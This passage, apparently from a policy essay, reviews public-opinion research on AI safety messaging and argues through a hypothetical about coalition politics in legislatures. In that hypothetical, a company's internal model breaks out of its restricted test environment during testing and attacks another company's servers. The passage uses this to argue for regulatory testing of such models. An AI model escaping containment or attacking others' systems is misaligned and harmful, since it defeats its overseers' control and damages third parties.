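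The study by Trippenbach and colleagues supports reframing the safety case less than it first appears to. People in their focus groups cared about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The worry also differs by party. In a survey of 1,330 Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 50 per cent of employed Democrats feared losing their jobs or hours to AI, compared with 32 per cent of employed Republicans. The rules that Trippenbach and colleagues hope will extend to catastrophe, such as testing and audits, come from their example about suicide, whereas fear of unemployment leads more naturally to retraining schemes or benefits, which do not restrain developers.

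Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers outside their experience. They took these explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody had tested them directly for AI. A later test suggests that the lack of a familiar example matters a great deal.

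Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to a script. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering. Engagious does not report how many people took part or who paid. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement.

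### Support for which policy?

Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included an emergency off switch, federal testing and incident reports, as well as more say for citizens over data centres. This helps the case for broad alliances, since people apparently don't need to fear extinction to support rules against it. But participants gave up nothing by agreeing to an off switch in a focus group, and their answers don't show which policy they would fight for if they could have only one.

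Questions that force a choice are more informative. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters conducted on 10 and 11 June. The poll presented standards as a way to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while its no-regulation option put all responsibility on users. This wording probably increased support for standards.

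| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Local data centre with safeguards, or a ban on it | 47% | 38% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI ranged from 21 to 63 per cent, depending on the alternative offered. In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. A campaigner for a halt could accurately quote the 82 per cent, and an opponent could accurately quote the 21. The two figures are hard to compare because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and because AI could be more powerful than today's without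 being smarter than people.

What counts as success therefore depends on the remedy the original argument called for. The poll's finding that the public prefers standards to a ban is a problem for MIRI, which wants to halt development, but encouraging for the many other safety researchers who want enforceable standards. Even a halt might not be enough. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objects that campaigners assume, without explaining why, that slower development will be more careful.

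Language that appeals to officials may also do little to persuade voters. The institute described federal oversight in eight ways, and the least popular, with 59 per cent support, was national security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what Trump's order set up. The argument about China also seems less persuasive to the public than in Washington. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) surveyed 1,741 registered voters, who preferred rules even if America might lose its lead. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that China would not restrain itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

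In Britain, hostility to the rich has proved useful for building alliances. For its *UK AI Compass Report*, Diffusion surveyed 2,774 adults and tested five policy messages. Only the message about restraining the power of technology billionaires appealed to both Green voters on the left and Reform voters on the populist right. That framing shifts responsibility to the billionaires and so may change the remedy. A government could break up their companies or take them over without making the models any easier to control.

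### A vote won on child safety

An alliance can win a vote on a bill that does nothing about loss of control. Suppose 25 members of a 100-member legislature would vote for a bill to prevent it. Another 35 aren't convinced of that danger but have met parents whose children were harmed by chatbots. Safety advocates campaign with the parents for a bill that requires age checks, makes companies test how their chatbots respond to talk of self-harm, and lets families sue. The bill passes 60 to 40.

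A year later, a developer trains a powerful model for its own programmers. During a test, the model breaks out of its restricted environment and attacks another company's servers. No child has used it, so the age checks and the self-harm tests don't apply, and no family has grounds to sue. The advocates' message got attention and the public supported the policy, but the law did not make the escape less likely.

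The advocates then propose an amendment that would let a regulator test any powerful model, including those used only inside a company. The industry, which had tolerated the child-safety bill, threatens to fight the amendment and reopen the whole law. Fifteen of the 35 withdraw their support to protect what the parents have already won, and the amendment fails with 45 votes.

The advocates had more bargaining power before the first vote. The 35 could not pass a bill without the 25, so the advocates could have made the regulator's power a condition of their support. With 60 votes available and 51 needed, the bill could have lost up to nine supporters over that clause and still passed. If it had lost 10 or more, the advocates would have had to choose between a law for children and no law, and helping to protect children would still have been worthwhile for its own sake.

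That clause would have been harder to add if advocates had focused their message on jobs. A bill to protect children already requires somebody to test models, so legislators can widen the tests, whereas a bill that pays for retraining has no testing requirement to widen.

### What message tests can't settle

The experiments are most relevant to claims about how people react to a message. They contradict the strong claim that the public can't take extinction seriously, and they give little support to the claim that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They also suggest that Alfour is too optimistic about persuasion, at least with conservative voters.

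No study that tests messages has tracked an alliance through the drafting of a bill, when Critch's account predicts trouble. No one has tested whether public anger about AI's effects on jobs or children leads legislators to pass rules that cover catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns drawing on this anger could win age limits or parental controls for chatbots and go no further.

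Some of this could be tested with randomized briefings. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills. He chose four of 16 bills at random for each legislator so that he could see whether the information changed their positions. A safety group could randomly assign some legislators to a briefing about extinction and others to one about children, then record how they voted on a clause covering models that no child would use. Leicht's warning about neutrality would be much harder to test, because damage to an expert's reputation might appear only after several elections, and no researcher can assign experts to political alliances at random.
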